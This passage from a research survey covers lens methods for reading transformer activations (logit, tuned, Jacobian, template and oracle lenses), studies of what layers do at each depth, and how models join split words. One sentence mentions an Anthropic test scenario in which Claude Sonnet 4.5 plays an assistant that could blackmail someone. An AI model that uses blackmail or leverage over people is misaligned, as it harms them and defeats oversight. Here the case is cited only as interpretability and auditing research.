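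For changes in weights, Petrowitsch and colleagues found that the J++-lens ranked the target higher than the logit lens in all 12 settings they tried, and higher than the J-lens in 11. The J-lens had a better median rank across layers than the logit lens in 10 settings, but rarely a better combined rank, because it also pushed up the same unrelated tokens in many layers. For changes in vectors, neither new lens was consistently better. Each result comes from one training run on a single small model, and they advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. The tests also decode differences between two models, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the lenses decode a single model's vectors.

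*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) tested the method on Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. The prompts presented falsehoods about 25 facts in five ways. In 25 cases, the model accepted the falsehood although the J-lens ranked the true answer highly in the model's later middle layers. Removing the false token's direction from the vectors made the model give the correct answer in 11 of these 25 cases. Removing a random direction, an unrelated token's direction or the true token's direction did not produce the correct answer in any of them.

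Davide and Collovà report the 44% for directions from either the J-lens or the plain output matrix. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the logit and tuned lenses as mainly decoding tools, of little use for interventions, but here the logit lens's directions seem to have worked just as well. The choice of layers may explain this. Layers 19 to 29 of Minerva's 32 are about 59% to 91% of the way through the model, and in Sonnet 4.5 the logit lens and J-lens begin to converge at a similar depth. An experiment in earlier layers might show a difference between the two lenses.

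Davide and Collovà also trained a linear probe that distinguished true from false statements with 77% accuracy at layer 10. Removing the probe's direction restored none of the correct answers. They conclude that a model can represent information that doesn't control its output. Their results are consistent with this, but the two interventions weren't closely matched, since the probe's direction represented truth in general and the successful directions represented particular false answers in later layers.

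*j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. In the remaining layer the two were almost tied, at ranks 220 and 221. Using more data or retuning the method didn't reverse the result. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so the J-lens has less to correct there than in GPT-Neo. The choice of tokens counted as correct also matters, since the J-lens does worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token even in Claude. Still, using an average slope evidently doesn't improve on the logit lens for every model and purpose.

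Correcting a vector's coordinates also doesn't guarantee that it has a one-word label. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* describes a model whose MLP units take values between 0 and 1, so that researchers can see when each unit is active. Most units respond to a specific set of contexts, but only about half write something that decodes to a recognisable category of words, even with a tuned lens to correct the coordinates. The rest tend to represent abstract concepts.

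*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, describes the J-lens as a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens that should be useful in practice, such as for generating hypotheses during audits, but limited. That seems right for large models. For small models, or for layers near the output, the logit lens may work as well without any fitting.

### Which directions survive the average

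Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, asked why the average should be informative at all, since an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. They illustrated the problem in four open models by comparing the average with individual Jacobians. Their answer is that the J-lens favours directions with large and consistent effects. For a direction v of length 1, they show that

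‖J_l v‖ = a(v) ρ_τ(v) ρ_c(v)

The three factors are:

- **Magnitude, a(v).** The average size of the effect that a small push along v has on the final vectors.
- **Lag coherence, ρ_τ(v).** The share of this size that remains after averaging over later positions in the same text.
- **Context coherence, ρ_c(v).** The share of the remainder that survives averaging over different contexts.

In the spider example, if the effects on different tokens are perpendicular, the push has an effect of size √(1 + 9), or about 3.16, in each context. The average effect has size 1.38, so the context coherence is 0.44. The coherence would be 1 if the push had the same effect in every context. If the push raised a token's score in half of the contexts and lowered it equally in the others, the average effect would be zero, even though the push changed the score in every context.

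Averaging over positions similarly cancels an effect that alternates between +1 and −1 from one token to the next, but preserves a steady one. The J-lens should therefore favour steady information, such as a document's topic, over information that changes quickly, such as the type of word. Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on artificial sequences, using both an optimal predictor and a small transformer. When they changed how coherent a feature was, the J-lens's response changed as the theory predicted.

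They also propose variants for information that changes at a regular rate. These multiply the effect on a position τ tokens later by e^(−iωτ) before averaging. With ω = π, this factor alternates between −1 and +1, so effects that switch sign with each token add up, while steady effects cancel.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret the J-lens as an expectation over future readouts. They find that most of the Jacobian's energy, a measure of the overall size of its entries, lies in effects on a few nearby positions. This can be consistent with the theory of Ostrow and colleagues, because nearby effects can be the largest even if only the steady effects remain after averaging among the more distant ones. Yan and colleagues use this analysis to propose a modified J-lens, which they report is significantly better at reading out correct intermediate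 concepts.

Yan and colleagues treat the J-lens as an approximate least-squares map from the intermediate vector to the output, which would make it close to the regression of Din and colleagues. Stein's lemma supports this if the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve. The lemma states that the average slope of a function of a Gaussian vector equals the slope of the best-fitting linear map. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer vectors are far from Gaussian, because a few of their values are enormous.

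A simple example supports the objection. Suppose a coordinate x is −1 in nine contexts out of ten and 9 in the tenth, and a neuron outputs 2x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The neuron's slope is 0 in nine contexts and 2 in the tenth, so the average slope is 0.2. The regression line passes through (−1, 0) and (9, 18), so its slope is 1.8. If x followed a bell curve centred on zero, both slopes would be 1.

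### What one matrix per layer can't represent

The neuron in this example also shows a limit of the J-lens. The neuron's average slope, 0.2, isn't its slope in any context. When x is 9, multiplying by 0.2 gives 1.8, but the neuron outputs 18. With more examples, we could estimate the average more precisely, but it still wouldn't fit the individual contexts. A regression does better here because the neuron takes only two values, and a straight line can pass through two points. With many inputs and many nonlinear steps, no linear map, including a regression, will be exact.

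Part of the problem is that the slopes in J_l describe the effects of small changes, but the J-lens multiplies J_l by the entire vector. Even in a single context, this would reproduce the final vector only if everything after layer l were linear and added no constant. The J-lens also has no b_l, so it leaves out the average later update, one of the sources of bias that the tuned lens corrects. This may be harmless or even helpful for finding intermediate concepts, but it means that the probabilities in a J-lens readout aren't good estimates of what the model will output.

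Attention adds another difficulty because it can send the same information to different places depending on the text. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt containing "today is opposite day", after which the model has to process each feature differently. A matrix averaged over ordinary text can't capture the effect of that instruction. Gurnee and colleagues tried holding the attention weights fixed while computing the slopes, so that the result reflected only the information moved and not changes in the weights. This sometimes increased the effect of interventions, but their overall results stayed much the same.

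The readouts still rank single tokens, although Gurnee and colleagues have extended the method to phrases. They couldn't interpret some readouts, even in the layers where the J-lens works best. These might reflect noise in the average, concepts with no single-token name, or meaningful content they failed to recognise.

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, most J-lens readouts are noise. These layers may not yet contain concepts that the model could put into words, or they may contain them in a form that the average slope can't capture because so many nonlinear steps separate these layers from the output. Gurnee and colleagues say their evidence doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

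## What happens at which depth

If the J-lens gives noise in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, those layers may hold nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens may be unable to read them. The same ambiguity affects any account of a model's layers that relies on token readouts. Researchers have therefore also deleted layers, swapped them and copied vectors between texts. These methods can show what a layer does without decoding its vector. The results suggest a rough order of stages, from combining neighbouring words to choosing the next token, but accounts differ on where each stage begins.

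### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, either deleted a single layer or swapped two neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. When they deleted a layer, its input passed unchanged to the next one. If the change was outside the first and last layers, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining, and models with more layers lost less accuracy.

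Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one. If the two layers compute the updates f and g, the normal order gives

h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))

and the swapped order gives

h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))

If neither update depends much on the other, both results are close to h + f(h) + g(h), whereas deleting a layer removes its update altogether. The small effect of swaps therefore suggests that neighbouring middle layers work fairly independently on ordinary text. Maths problems are an exception. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts note that earlier studies of such interventions all found that they hurt performance on maths more than on other tasks.

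Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions and left the probability spread over many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding. Swapping the last two layers also ruined the Pythia models' predictions but left GPT-2's mostly unchanged. GPT-2 was generally more robust, perhaps because its training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, or because each of its layers has fewer parameters.

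### Four proposed stages

From these results and further measurements, which also covered Microsoft's Phi models, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

1. **Detokenization.** The first layers combine pieces of words and nearby words into whole words and names.
2. **Feature engineering.** Until about the middle, layers build up information about the context but make little progress towards the next token.
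3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about halfway, many components each raise the scores of plausible next tokens.
4. **Residual sharpening.** The last layers remove information that is no longer useful and adjust the model's confidence.

Attention in the early layers puts more of its weight on the previous five tokens than attention in later layers does, which fits the first stage. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) find that English word pieces are joined in a single early layer of Llama 2 7B. The evidence for the second stage is that probes for place and time, from earlier work by Gurnee and Tegmark, improve a great deal there, while the KL divergence between the logit lens's output and the final prediction barely falls.

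For the last two stages, Lad and colleagues multiplied each MLP neuron's output weights by W_U to get its effect on every token's logit. A prediction neuron strongly raises the logits of a few tokens and hardly affects the rest, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers a few. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of depth. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the final layers. The KL divergence starts to fall quickly where prediction neurons appear. Both measurements use W_U, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be, and neither would detect computation that earlier layers did toward the prediction in other coordinates.

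Lad and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons to detect whether the next token ends in "-ing". Groups of neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. This shows that the information is spread across neurons, but not that the model combines them the way the probe does.

The name of the fourth stage can mislead, because in some Pythia models the entropy of the readouts rises in the last layers, meaning the model becomes less confident. This is consistent with Stolfo and colleagues' finding that some neurons limit the loss from confident mistakes. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that different kinds of token may progress differently.

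### Early guesses that later layers replace

The common words that Gupta and colleagues found in early layers with the tuned lens may be first guesses at the next token. The researchers gave four models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the top token after each layer. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, though those ten made up only about a third of the model's final predictions.

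Almost 80% of these early guesses differed from the final prediction. When the first layer's top token was outside the 1,000 most frequent, it almost always differed from the final prediction. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". A common token is the most likely to be right when there is little context, and later layers replace it as they incorporate more.

However, the guess may come from the lens rather than the model. A tuned lens that could extract no information from a vector would do best in training by always giving the average of the model's final predictions, in which common tokens rank highest. Gupta and colleagues tested for a training bias by fitting a new lens that gave "the" a thousandth of its usual weight, but "the" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers. This makes a simple training bias less likely, though they tested only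 one token.

The first layer's vector probably contains some information about the next token, even if the model hasn't yet formed a prediction, because 20% of the lens's guesses at that layer match the final prediction. A lens that always output "the" would probably match less often, since "the" makes up only 4% to 5% of ordinary text.

How long the refinement takes depends on the token. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, when the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until around layer 20. In Pythia, the first, second and third tokens of correct three-token answers such as "New York City" began to rank highly around layers 27, 20 and 12. This fits the idea that choosing the answer is the hard part, because "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text.

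Gupta and colleagues also ran a test without a lens. They copied the vector at the answer position from a sentiment question with the options "positive" and "negative" into a multiple-choice question with the options A to D. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, since the remaining layers could still identify the right options. When they did it beyond a certain layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative" instead.

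In three of the four models, the layer where the valid options filled the tuned lens's top ranks predicted this change well. In Llama 3 8B, that layer came after the change, partly because "neutral", which wasn't an option, also ranked highly.

### Whether the top tokens settle in order

A model's top token often stops changing before the last layer. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, used the logit lens to study the layers after that point. In one example from GPT-2 XL, "toy" ranks first from layer 44 on, "ball" ranks second from layer 45 and "ribbon" ranks third from layer 46.

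To see how common this order is, they analysed 60,000 tokens of news text. At each position, they compared the layers at which the top five places settled, leaving out places that never settled before the last layer. If C pairs of places settled in order of rank, and D pairs settled in the wrong order or at the same layer, the score is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

For example, if the first three places settle at layers 40, 44 and 44, two pairs are in order and one is tied, so the score is 1/3. GPT-2 XL averaged 0.187, which means about 59% of pairs were in order. The tendency is weak but real, since none of 1,000 random reshufflings of the layers scored as high. An untrained GPT-2 XL scored 0.082, which means about 54% of pairs were in order.

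Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model determines one place in the ranking at a time, then switches to the next. Their classifier identified the place the model was supposedly determining from a vector with 91% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance. They also copied vectors between positions with the same final prediction. In one case, "artist" settled at layer 25 in the first position but did not settle until layer 40 in the second. Copying a vector from a layer after the token had settled often made the token settle immediately in the new position, while copying one from an earlier layer almost never did.

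The gaps between logits may be enough to explain this more simply. The top token often leads by a wide margin, while lower-ranked tokens are closer together. If the logits are 12, 9, 8.5 and 8.4, late updates that shift them by 0.2 can swap the third and fourth tokens but not the first and second. This could make the ranks settle in some order even in an untrained model. Copying a vector would also copy the top token's lead, so the experiment's result can be explained without a switch.

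When GPT-2 XL's top token was wrong, its second choice was more often correct if it had settled early. It was correct 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17% of the time if the last layer determined it.

### What the second half of the network adds

Csordás and colleagues tested how much layers build on one another in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly using ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. They skipped one layer and measured the relative change in each later layer's update:

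‖u − u_skip‖ / ‖u‖

where u is the layer's normal update and u_skip is its update after the skip. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates much more than skipping one in the second half. But layers in the second half were about equally important for the current prediction.

They then skipped the layer only at earlier positions and looked at the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers near the top. This suggests that layers in the second half mainly adjust the current prediction, without producing results for other layers and positions to use.

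The cosine similarity between updates and the existing vector also changed from mostly negative to positive around the middle of the network. Earlier updates tended to erase parts of the vector, while later ones tended to strengthen it. The logit lens's readouts began to approach the final prediction at about the same depth.

To find out whether larger models use their extra layers for new computations, Csordás and colleagues fitted a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 14B version. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, so vectors halfway through the small model best predicted those halfway through the large one. The researchers conclude that the larger model mostly spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. The maps show that the models have similar information at similar relative depths. But they don't rule out new computations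 in the larger model, because the results of those would be in the part of its vectors that the maps failed to predict.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

A model that solves a problem in steps needs the result of one step before it can start the next. Harder problems should therefore rely more on later layers. Csordás and colleagues measured this with a depth score,

d = Σ l e_l / Σ e_l

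where e_l is the effect of skipping layer l on later computations at future positions. If only layers 10 and 50 matter, with effects of 3 and 1, the score is 20. If their effects are equal, it is 30. The score didn't rise with the number of steps in factual questions or with the difficulty of maths problems, although they tested only 20 examples at each level.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used a more controlled task in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* and found a partly different result. Their prompts were short stories about family relations. If Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, for example, the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The stories required combining 2 to 10 relations, but the answer was always a single token.

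In some larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, the logit lens began to show correct answers to easy stories several layers earlier than correct answers to hard ones. Most smaller models didn't show this difference, but they were also bad at the task.

Curth and colleagues then changed one relation in a story and copied single vectors from the run on the original story into the run on the changed one. This showed where the model still held information about that relation. In longer stories, the information generally left its original position at an earlier layer. It also tended to reach the final position earlier, but not in a test with more varied stories. So models may handle longer stories partly by starting to combine information sooner. A search for activity in later layers could miss this.

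Csordás and colleagues also averaged their score over all the tokens in an answer and used the datasets' own difficulty levels, so they could have missed small differences. Even so, Curth and colleagues describe their evidence from pretrained models as limited.

The effect was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on the task. When all the weights were trained, correct answers to harder stories appeared in later layers, especially in larger models, but the models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. Models in which only the attention blocks were trained kept their language ability and handled longer stories. In these models, answers appeared at similar depths for easy and hard stories, although the harder stories took more layers of combining information.

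This suggests that a general-purpose model is less able to devote layers to a hard problem, because it uses the same layers for all other text. Csordás and colleagues likewise found that small transformers they trained from scratch on maths used more depth for later steps, so the architecture does not force a model to use a fixed depth.

### Three bands in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) divides Sonnet 4.5 into an early "sensory" band, a middle "workspace" band and a late "motor" band. The middle band runs from about layer 38 to layer 92 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100. The paper names the bands by analogy with the brain but bases their boundaries on measurements of the model.

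One analysis compares the J-lens vectors of different layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how similar each pair of tokens' vectors is within a layer, then checks whether those similarities agree across layers. If "cat" is close to "dog" and far from "seven" in both layers, the score is high, even if all the vectors in one layer are rotated relative to the other. The layers fell into three blocks, although the changes were more gradual in other models. Gurnee and colleagues note that sampling only some of the layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are.

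They then measured the excess kurtosis of each readout's logits, which is high when a few logits stand far apart from the rest. It is zero for a bell curve and about 95 when 990 logits are 0 and 10 are 10. In Sonnet 4.5, it was near zero in the first third of the layers, as expected of noise, then rose before falling in the last few layers.

Persistence across positions followed a similar pattern. Gurnee and colleagues measured how often the same token stayed at the top of the J-lens readout at nearby positions, compared with positions in shuffled order. The rate was close to chance in the early layers and highest in the middle band, which suggests that the middle layers carry content that lasts longer than a single word, such as a topic. In the last layers the rate fell back towards chance, while the J-lens became much better at predicting the next token.

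All these measurements depend on the J-lens, so the early band could simply be where the lens fails. To check the boundary at layer 38 in another way, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model ambiguous inputs. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and varied α from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured where the vector lay between those for the two unmixed countries:

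s = (h_mix − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

The value s is 0 for country B and 1 for country A. If h_B is (0, 0), h_A is (4, 0) and h_mix is (1.6, 1), s is 0.4. The calculation doesn't use the J-lens or any other token readout.

In early layers, s rose smoothly with α, so a mixture with 40% of country A gave a vector about 40% of the way towards country A. From around layer 38, s stayed near 0 or 1 and jumped between them at some value of α. Even with the most ambiguous mixture, the vectors for individual prompts tended to favour one country or the other.

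The experiment is good evidence that something changes in the model itself near layer 38, not just in the lens. It doesn't establish that the earlier layers are empty. When the input was unambiguous, the country's name appeared in the J-lens readouts after only a few layers, though this may only reflect the name in the input. The test also used artificial embeddings and one kind of word, so other concepts may settle at other depths.

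### Where the accounts conflict

The table lists the main changes in order of depth. Percentages are approximate.

| Study | Method | What changes | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Tuned lens | Determiners first rank top | 16% |
| Gurnee and colleagues | J-lens | Readouts become meaningful | 38% |
| Lad and colleagues | Logit lens | Readouts start to approach the final prediction | 50% |
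| Csordás and colleagues | Skipping layers | Layers stop having much effect on later positions | 50% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Tuned lens | Nouns, verbs and adjectives first rank top | 63% |
| Curth and colleagues | Logit lens | Family words become very probable | 67% |
| Gurnee and colleagues | J-lens | Next-token prediction takes over | 92% |

Many of these depths can be right at once, because they describe different events. But Lad and colleagues found little progress towards the next token in the first half of the network, while Gupta and colleagues found that some predictions were already correct by then. Both studied Pythia 6.9B, so the difference doesn't come from the model. They used different texts, but their different lenses are probably the main reason. The tuned lens can show an answer as soon as the vector makes it predictable, whereas the logit lens shows it only once the vector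 lines up with the output matrix. In the earlier question about the colour of Mars, the tuned lens likewise showed "red" early.

Which lens is better depends on the question. Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens because they wanted to know when an answer could be read directly from the vector, not what the vector would become after further processing. Lioubashevski and colleagues argue that the tuned lens could hide changes among lower-ranked tokens because it approximates the final output.

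The layer at which a token "appears" also depends on the definition. If a token ranks first at layer 20, loses first place at layer 24 and regains it permanently at layer 28, Gupta and colleagues' main measure gives 20, while Lioubashevski and colleagues' gives 28. Gupta and colleagues repeated their analysis using the last time a token crossed a given rank and found similar patterns, so this choice doesn't explain their main results.

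Training can also change the depth at which an answer becomes readable. In Curth and colleagues' tests, family words appeared earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models, although the architectures are similar. Fine-tuning all the weights made the words appear much earlier, particularly in larger models. A model with a late readout may therefore be keeping its information in different coordinates for longer rather than computing the answer later.

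The middle band in Sonnet 4.5 also extends far into the second half of the layers, which is somewhat at odds with Csordás and colleagues' view of that half. A concept that a layer writes at 45% of depth can remain in the residual stream at 90%, so the J-lens may keep detecting it even if the layers in between add little. This would partly reconcile the two results. But the J-lens also showed Sonnet 4.5 moving from "Mars" to "red" within the middle band, which looks more like a step in a calculation than a small adjustment. The studies used different models and tasks, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

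The accounts agree more about the last few layers, which deal mainly with the next token. These layers don't always improve the answer. On Curth and colleagues' hardest stories, the logit lens gave the correct answer up to 50% of the time in the intermediate layers of Phi-4-Reasoning, but the model's final accuracy was only 10%. The model's final top token was often a blank line to fill in, perhaps because the prompts lacked the chat format used in its training.

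## Words without a token and concepts shared across languages

Llama 2 7B's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", an example from *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024). None of these pieces has anything to do with north or east, so the model has to combine them before it can use the word. Lad and colleagues attribute this step, called detokenization, to the first layers. If it succeeds, the model has a vector for a word that has no row in W_E or W_U.

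Many languages have a word for a concept such as "flower", so a middle-layer vector might encode one of those words or something that they all share. Researchers have mostly debated this in relation to English, which dominates the training text of many models.

### Finding the whole word at its last piece

Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the last piece of a split word is the first position with access to the whole word. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether vectors at this position distinguish words from non-words. They took 10,000 English words that Llama 2 7B's tokenizer splits into two to four pieces, and made non-words by shuffling the pieces between words, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. They then classified each last-piece vector as a word or non-word using the labels of the four most similar vectors in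 the training set.

The classifier did little better than chance in the first few layers, but by layer 13 it distinguished words from non-words with 89% accuracy. At the second-to-last piece of longer words it reached only 61%, which Kaplan and colleagues take as evidence that the model recognises whole words and not just pieces that often occur together. The comparison is a little unfair, since the vector there is computed from less of the word.

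Kaplan and colleagues next took words from Wikipedia text that are single tokens for Llama 2 and split them at random into two to five pieces. For example, researchers can feed "cats" to the model as "ca" and "ts" and check whether the vector at "ts" comes to resemble the row for "cats". They ranked the rows of W_E instead of W_U because they wanted to identify the current word, not the next one. At layer 15, the original word ranked first more than 80% of the time, and 93% of words ranked first in at least one layer. When they introduced typing errors instead, the original word ranked first about 40% of the time at the best layer. The match rate fell after the middle layers, possibly because the vector was turning into a prediction of the next token.

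A word without its own token has no vocabulary row to compare its vector with. For these words, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into a new prompt and has the model express it in words. The prompt was "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", with the last piece's vector in place of X. To succeed, Llama 2 7B had to produce all the pieces of the word from that one vector. It did this for 64% of words with vectors from layers 5 to 7, although it had never received such vectors as input in training. For about 23% of the words, it failed with vectors from every layer.

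### Forgetting the pieces

Results from Feucht and colleagues make it less likely that a vector passes the repetition test just by storing the pieces side by side, without representing the word as a unit. They trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the token at a given position and its neighbours, up to three places back and one ahead. In the early layers, the probes' accuracy on the current and previous tokens dropped sharply at the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens, including "Star". The last pieces of ordinary multi-token words showed the same drop.

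Feucht and colleagues call this "erasure" and interpret it as a sign that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole. The model can still spell most such words from a single vector, so it must retain some information about the pieces, probably in a form that a linear probe can't read.

They turned the effect into a score for any sequence of n tokens that ends at position q:

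ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

Here δ(t, i) is the drop, between layers 1 and 9, in the probes' probability for the correct token at position t + i. The sum covers the two tokens before each position t in the sequence (i = −1 and i = −2). A drop is added if that earlier token belongs to the sequence and subtracted if it lies outside. Suppose that, at the last token of a two-token name, the probability of that token drops by 0.8 and that of the token before it by 0.7, while the drops for tokens outside the name total 0.2. The score is then (0.8 + 0.7 − 0.2)/5 = 0.26.

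Feucht and colleagues used the score to extract an "implicit vocabulary", a list of the sequences a model seems to treat as units. From 500 Wikipedia articles they recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B, of which 45% were multi-token words or names. The list missed more than 98% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama 3 8B, only about 5% of the recovered sequences were words or names. Its tokenizer has four times as many tokens, so it splits fewer words, and the list instead contained longer expressions such as "gold medalists". The probes are convincing evidence that erasure happens, but the score is a poor way to list a model's implicit vocabulary.

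### How attention and MLP blocks join the pieces

Kaplan and colleagues propose that attention first gathers the pieces of a word at the position of its last piece, and that MLP blocks then retrieve the whole word from their weights. In Llama 2 7B, the last piece of a two-token word attends strongly to the piece before it in the first two or three layers, and this attention then falls by up to 90%.

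Researchers tested the MLP's role by splitting words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removing the few MLP updates that decoded to the whole word. The share of words they could read from the vectors fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random updates made almost no difference. The test is partly circular, because it removes updates that decode to the whole word and then checks whether the word can still be decoded.

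In another version, Kaplan and colleagues asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split, and it answered correctly 88% of the time. Removing random MLP updates lowered this to 74%, and removing the updates that decoded to the country's name lowered it to 41%.

Busigin and Pinter separated the two blocks' roles more clearly by using pairs of split words. They measured how well the model reconstructs a split word by the cosine similarity, near the end of the network, between the vector at its last piece and the vector the model computes for the unsplit word. Llama 2 7B reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or", but reconstructs "error" badly from "err" and "or". Both words end in the same piece, so the difference must come from the first piece, through attention.

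When Busigin and Pinter copied the attention update of the model's second layer from the successful run into the failed one, the vector moved towards the successful word. Over some 6,400 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap in similarity to that word, raising the similarity from about 0.43 to 0.71. Other pairs shared their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". For these, copying the attention update closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP update closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one.

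Ordinary phrases also rely on attention to some extent, since "the cat" and "a cat" differ in an earlier token too. In a comparable test on such phrases, copying the attention update closed only 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words.

Busigin and Pinter also scaled the MLP update from zero to its normal size, and the similarity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They argue that this rules out the retrieval of stored words that Kaplan and colleagues describe, but that doesn't quite follow, because gradually scaling an update that came from a lookup would also have a gradual effect. Kaplan and colleagues also describe the model's internal lexicon as "soft", with several vectors combining to form one word, so the two accounts are closer than they seem.

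The two studies' results also seem to conflict on depth. Kaplan and colleagues could reliably read artificially split words only from about layer 8, but Busigin and Pinter found that a two-piece word's vector contains most of what later layers need after three layers. The methods probably explain the difference, since patching doesn't require the vector to line up with a token's row.

Longer words take more layers. Going from two pieces to three added about three layers, but each further piece added less than one. The middle pieces help by passing information along. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the vectors at all the middle pieces of five-piece words, the similarity at the last piece fell by up to 21%.

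Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in 12 models from eight families. Models with rotary position encoding, which makes relative positions available inside attention, joined the pieces within one to five layers. Models that add a learned position vector at the start, as GPT-2 does, took five to ten layers. Rotary models might need fewer layers because their attention heads can pick out the previous token directly, but Busigin and Pinter haven't tested this explanation.

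Models can fail to join the pieces of a split word, which affects the output. Llama 2 7B processes "ad" plus "vanced" almost exactly like "advanced", and its candidates for the next token include "technology". After "advance" plus "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it processes the "d" as the start of a new word. In the fifth of splits most similar to the unsplit word, the top next-token prediction matched that of the unsplit word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the least similar fifth. The method needs a single-token form of each word as a reference, so the experiments can't show whether rare words and names that are always split go through the same process.

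Kaplan and colleagues also gave such words their own rows in the model's input and output matrices. For each multi-token word that Llama 2 7B could repeat, they took the vector from the earliest layer where this worked and mapped it into both matrices. They then refined the new rows with a short training run, keeping the rest of the model fixed. Overall accuracy in predicting tokens fell only slightly, from 52.2% to 51.9% on English Wikipedia text and from 53.5% to 53.2% on Arabic text. A simpler method, which averaged the rows of each word's pieces, reduced accuracy on the Arabic text to 21.1%. Across three datasets, the new vocabulary entries reduced the number of tokens the model had to process by 10.5% to 14.5%.

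### J-lens vectors for words and phrases

A J-lens readout can show only one piece of a word that is split into several tokens. In an Anthropic test where Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant that could blackmail someone, the lens shows "black" and "ext", presumably the start of "extortion". The lens can't easily provide a direction for the whole word "blackmail", because the second piece's score depends on the model having already written the first.

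*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* proposes two extensions. For the template lens, Gurnee and colleagues made a list of about 12,700 common words. They had Claude write short passages that lead up to each word w and stop just before it, then averaged the model's vectors at the last position of those passages. The direction for w is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

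where μ_w is the average for w, μ is the average over all the passages, Σ is their covariance matrix and λ is a small constant that stabilises the inverse.

The inverse gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot. Suppose the average for "blackmail" differs from the overall average by (5, 1), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances of 100 and 1. The first difference is half a standard deviation, and the second is a full one. Ignoring λ, the direction is (0.05, 1), so almost all of its weight is on the second coordinate.

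Stein's lemma would make this direction approximate the J-lens's average slope, but only for Gaussian vectors, so the lemma is more a motivation than a proof. The template lens does identify "blackmail" in the example above. In a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, replacing the direction for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the answer from "Russian" to "German".

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens and the template lens on 126 multi-step questions whose unstated intermediate concept was one to four tokens long. The J-lens did well on single-token concepts but much worse on longer ones, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Interventions on 112 pairs of concepts showed the same pattern.

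The template lens lacks some of the J-lens's advantages, though. Like the tuned lens, it learns from what the model is about to output, and it sometimes skips to the answer in early layers. It also ranks some words highly in many texts where they make no sense. Users have to choose the vocabulary in advance and run the model a few hundred times for each word.

The oracle lens does not need a fixed list. Gurnee and colleagues trained one model to convert any short phrase into a direction of the template kind. They then used reinforcement learning to train another model, the oracle, to propose phrases whose directions add up to a given vector. In Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, they read ten phrases of four tokens from each vector. For a vector just before a function returns in some buggy code, the phrases included "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug.

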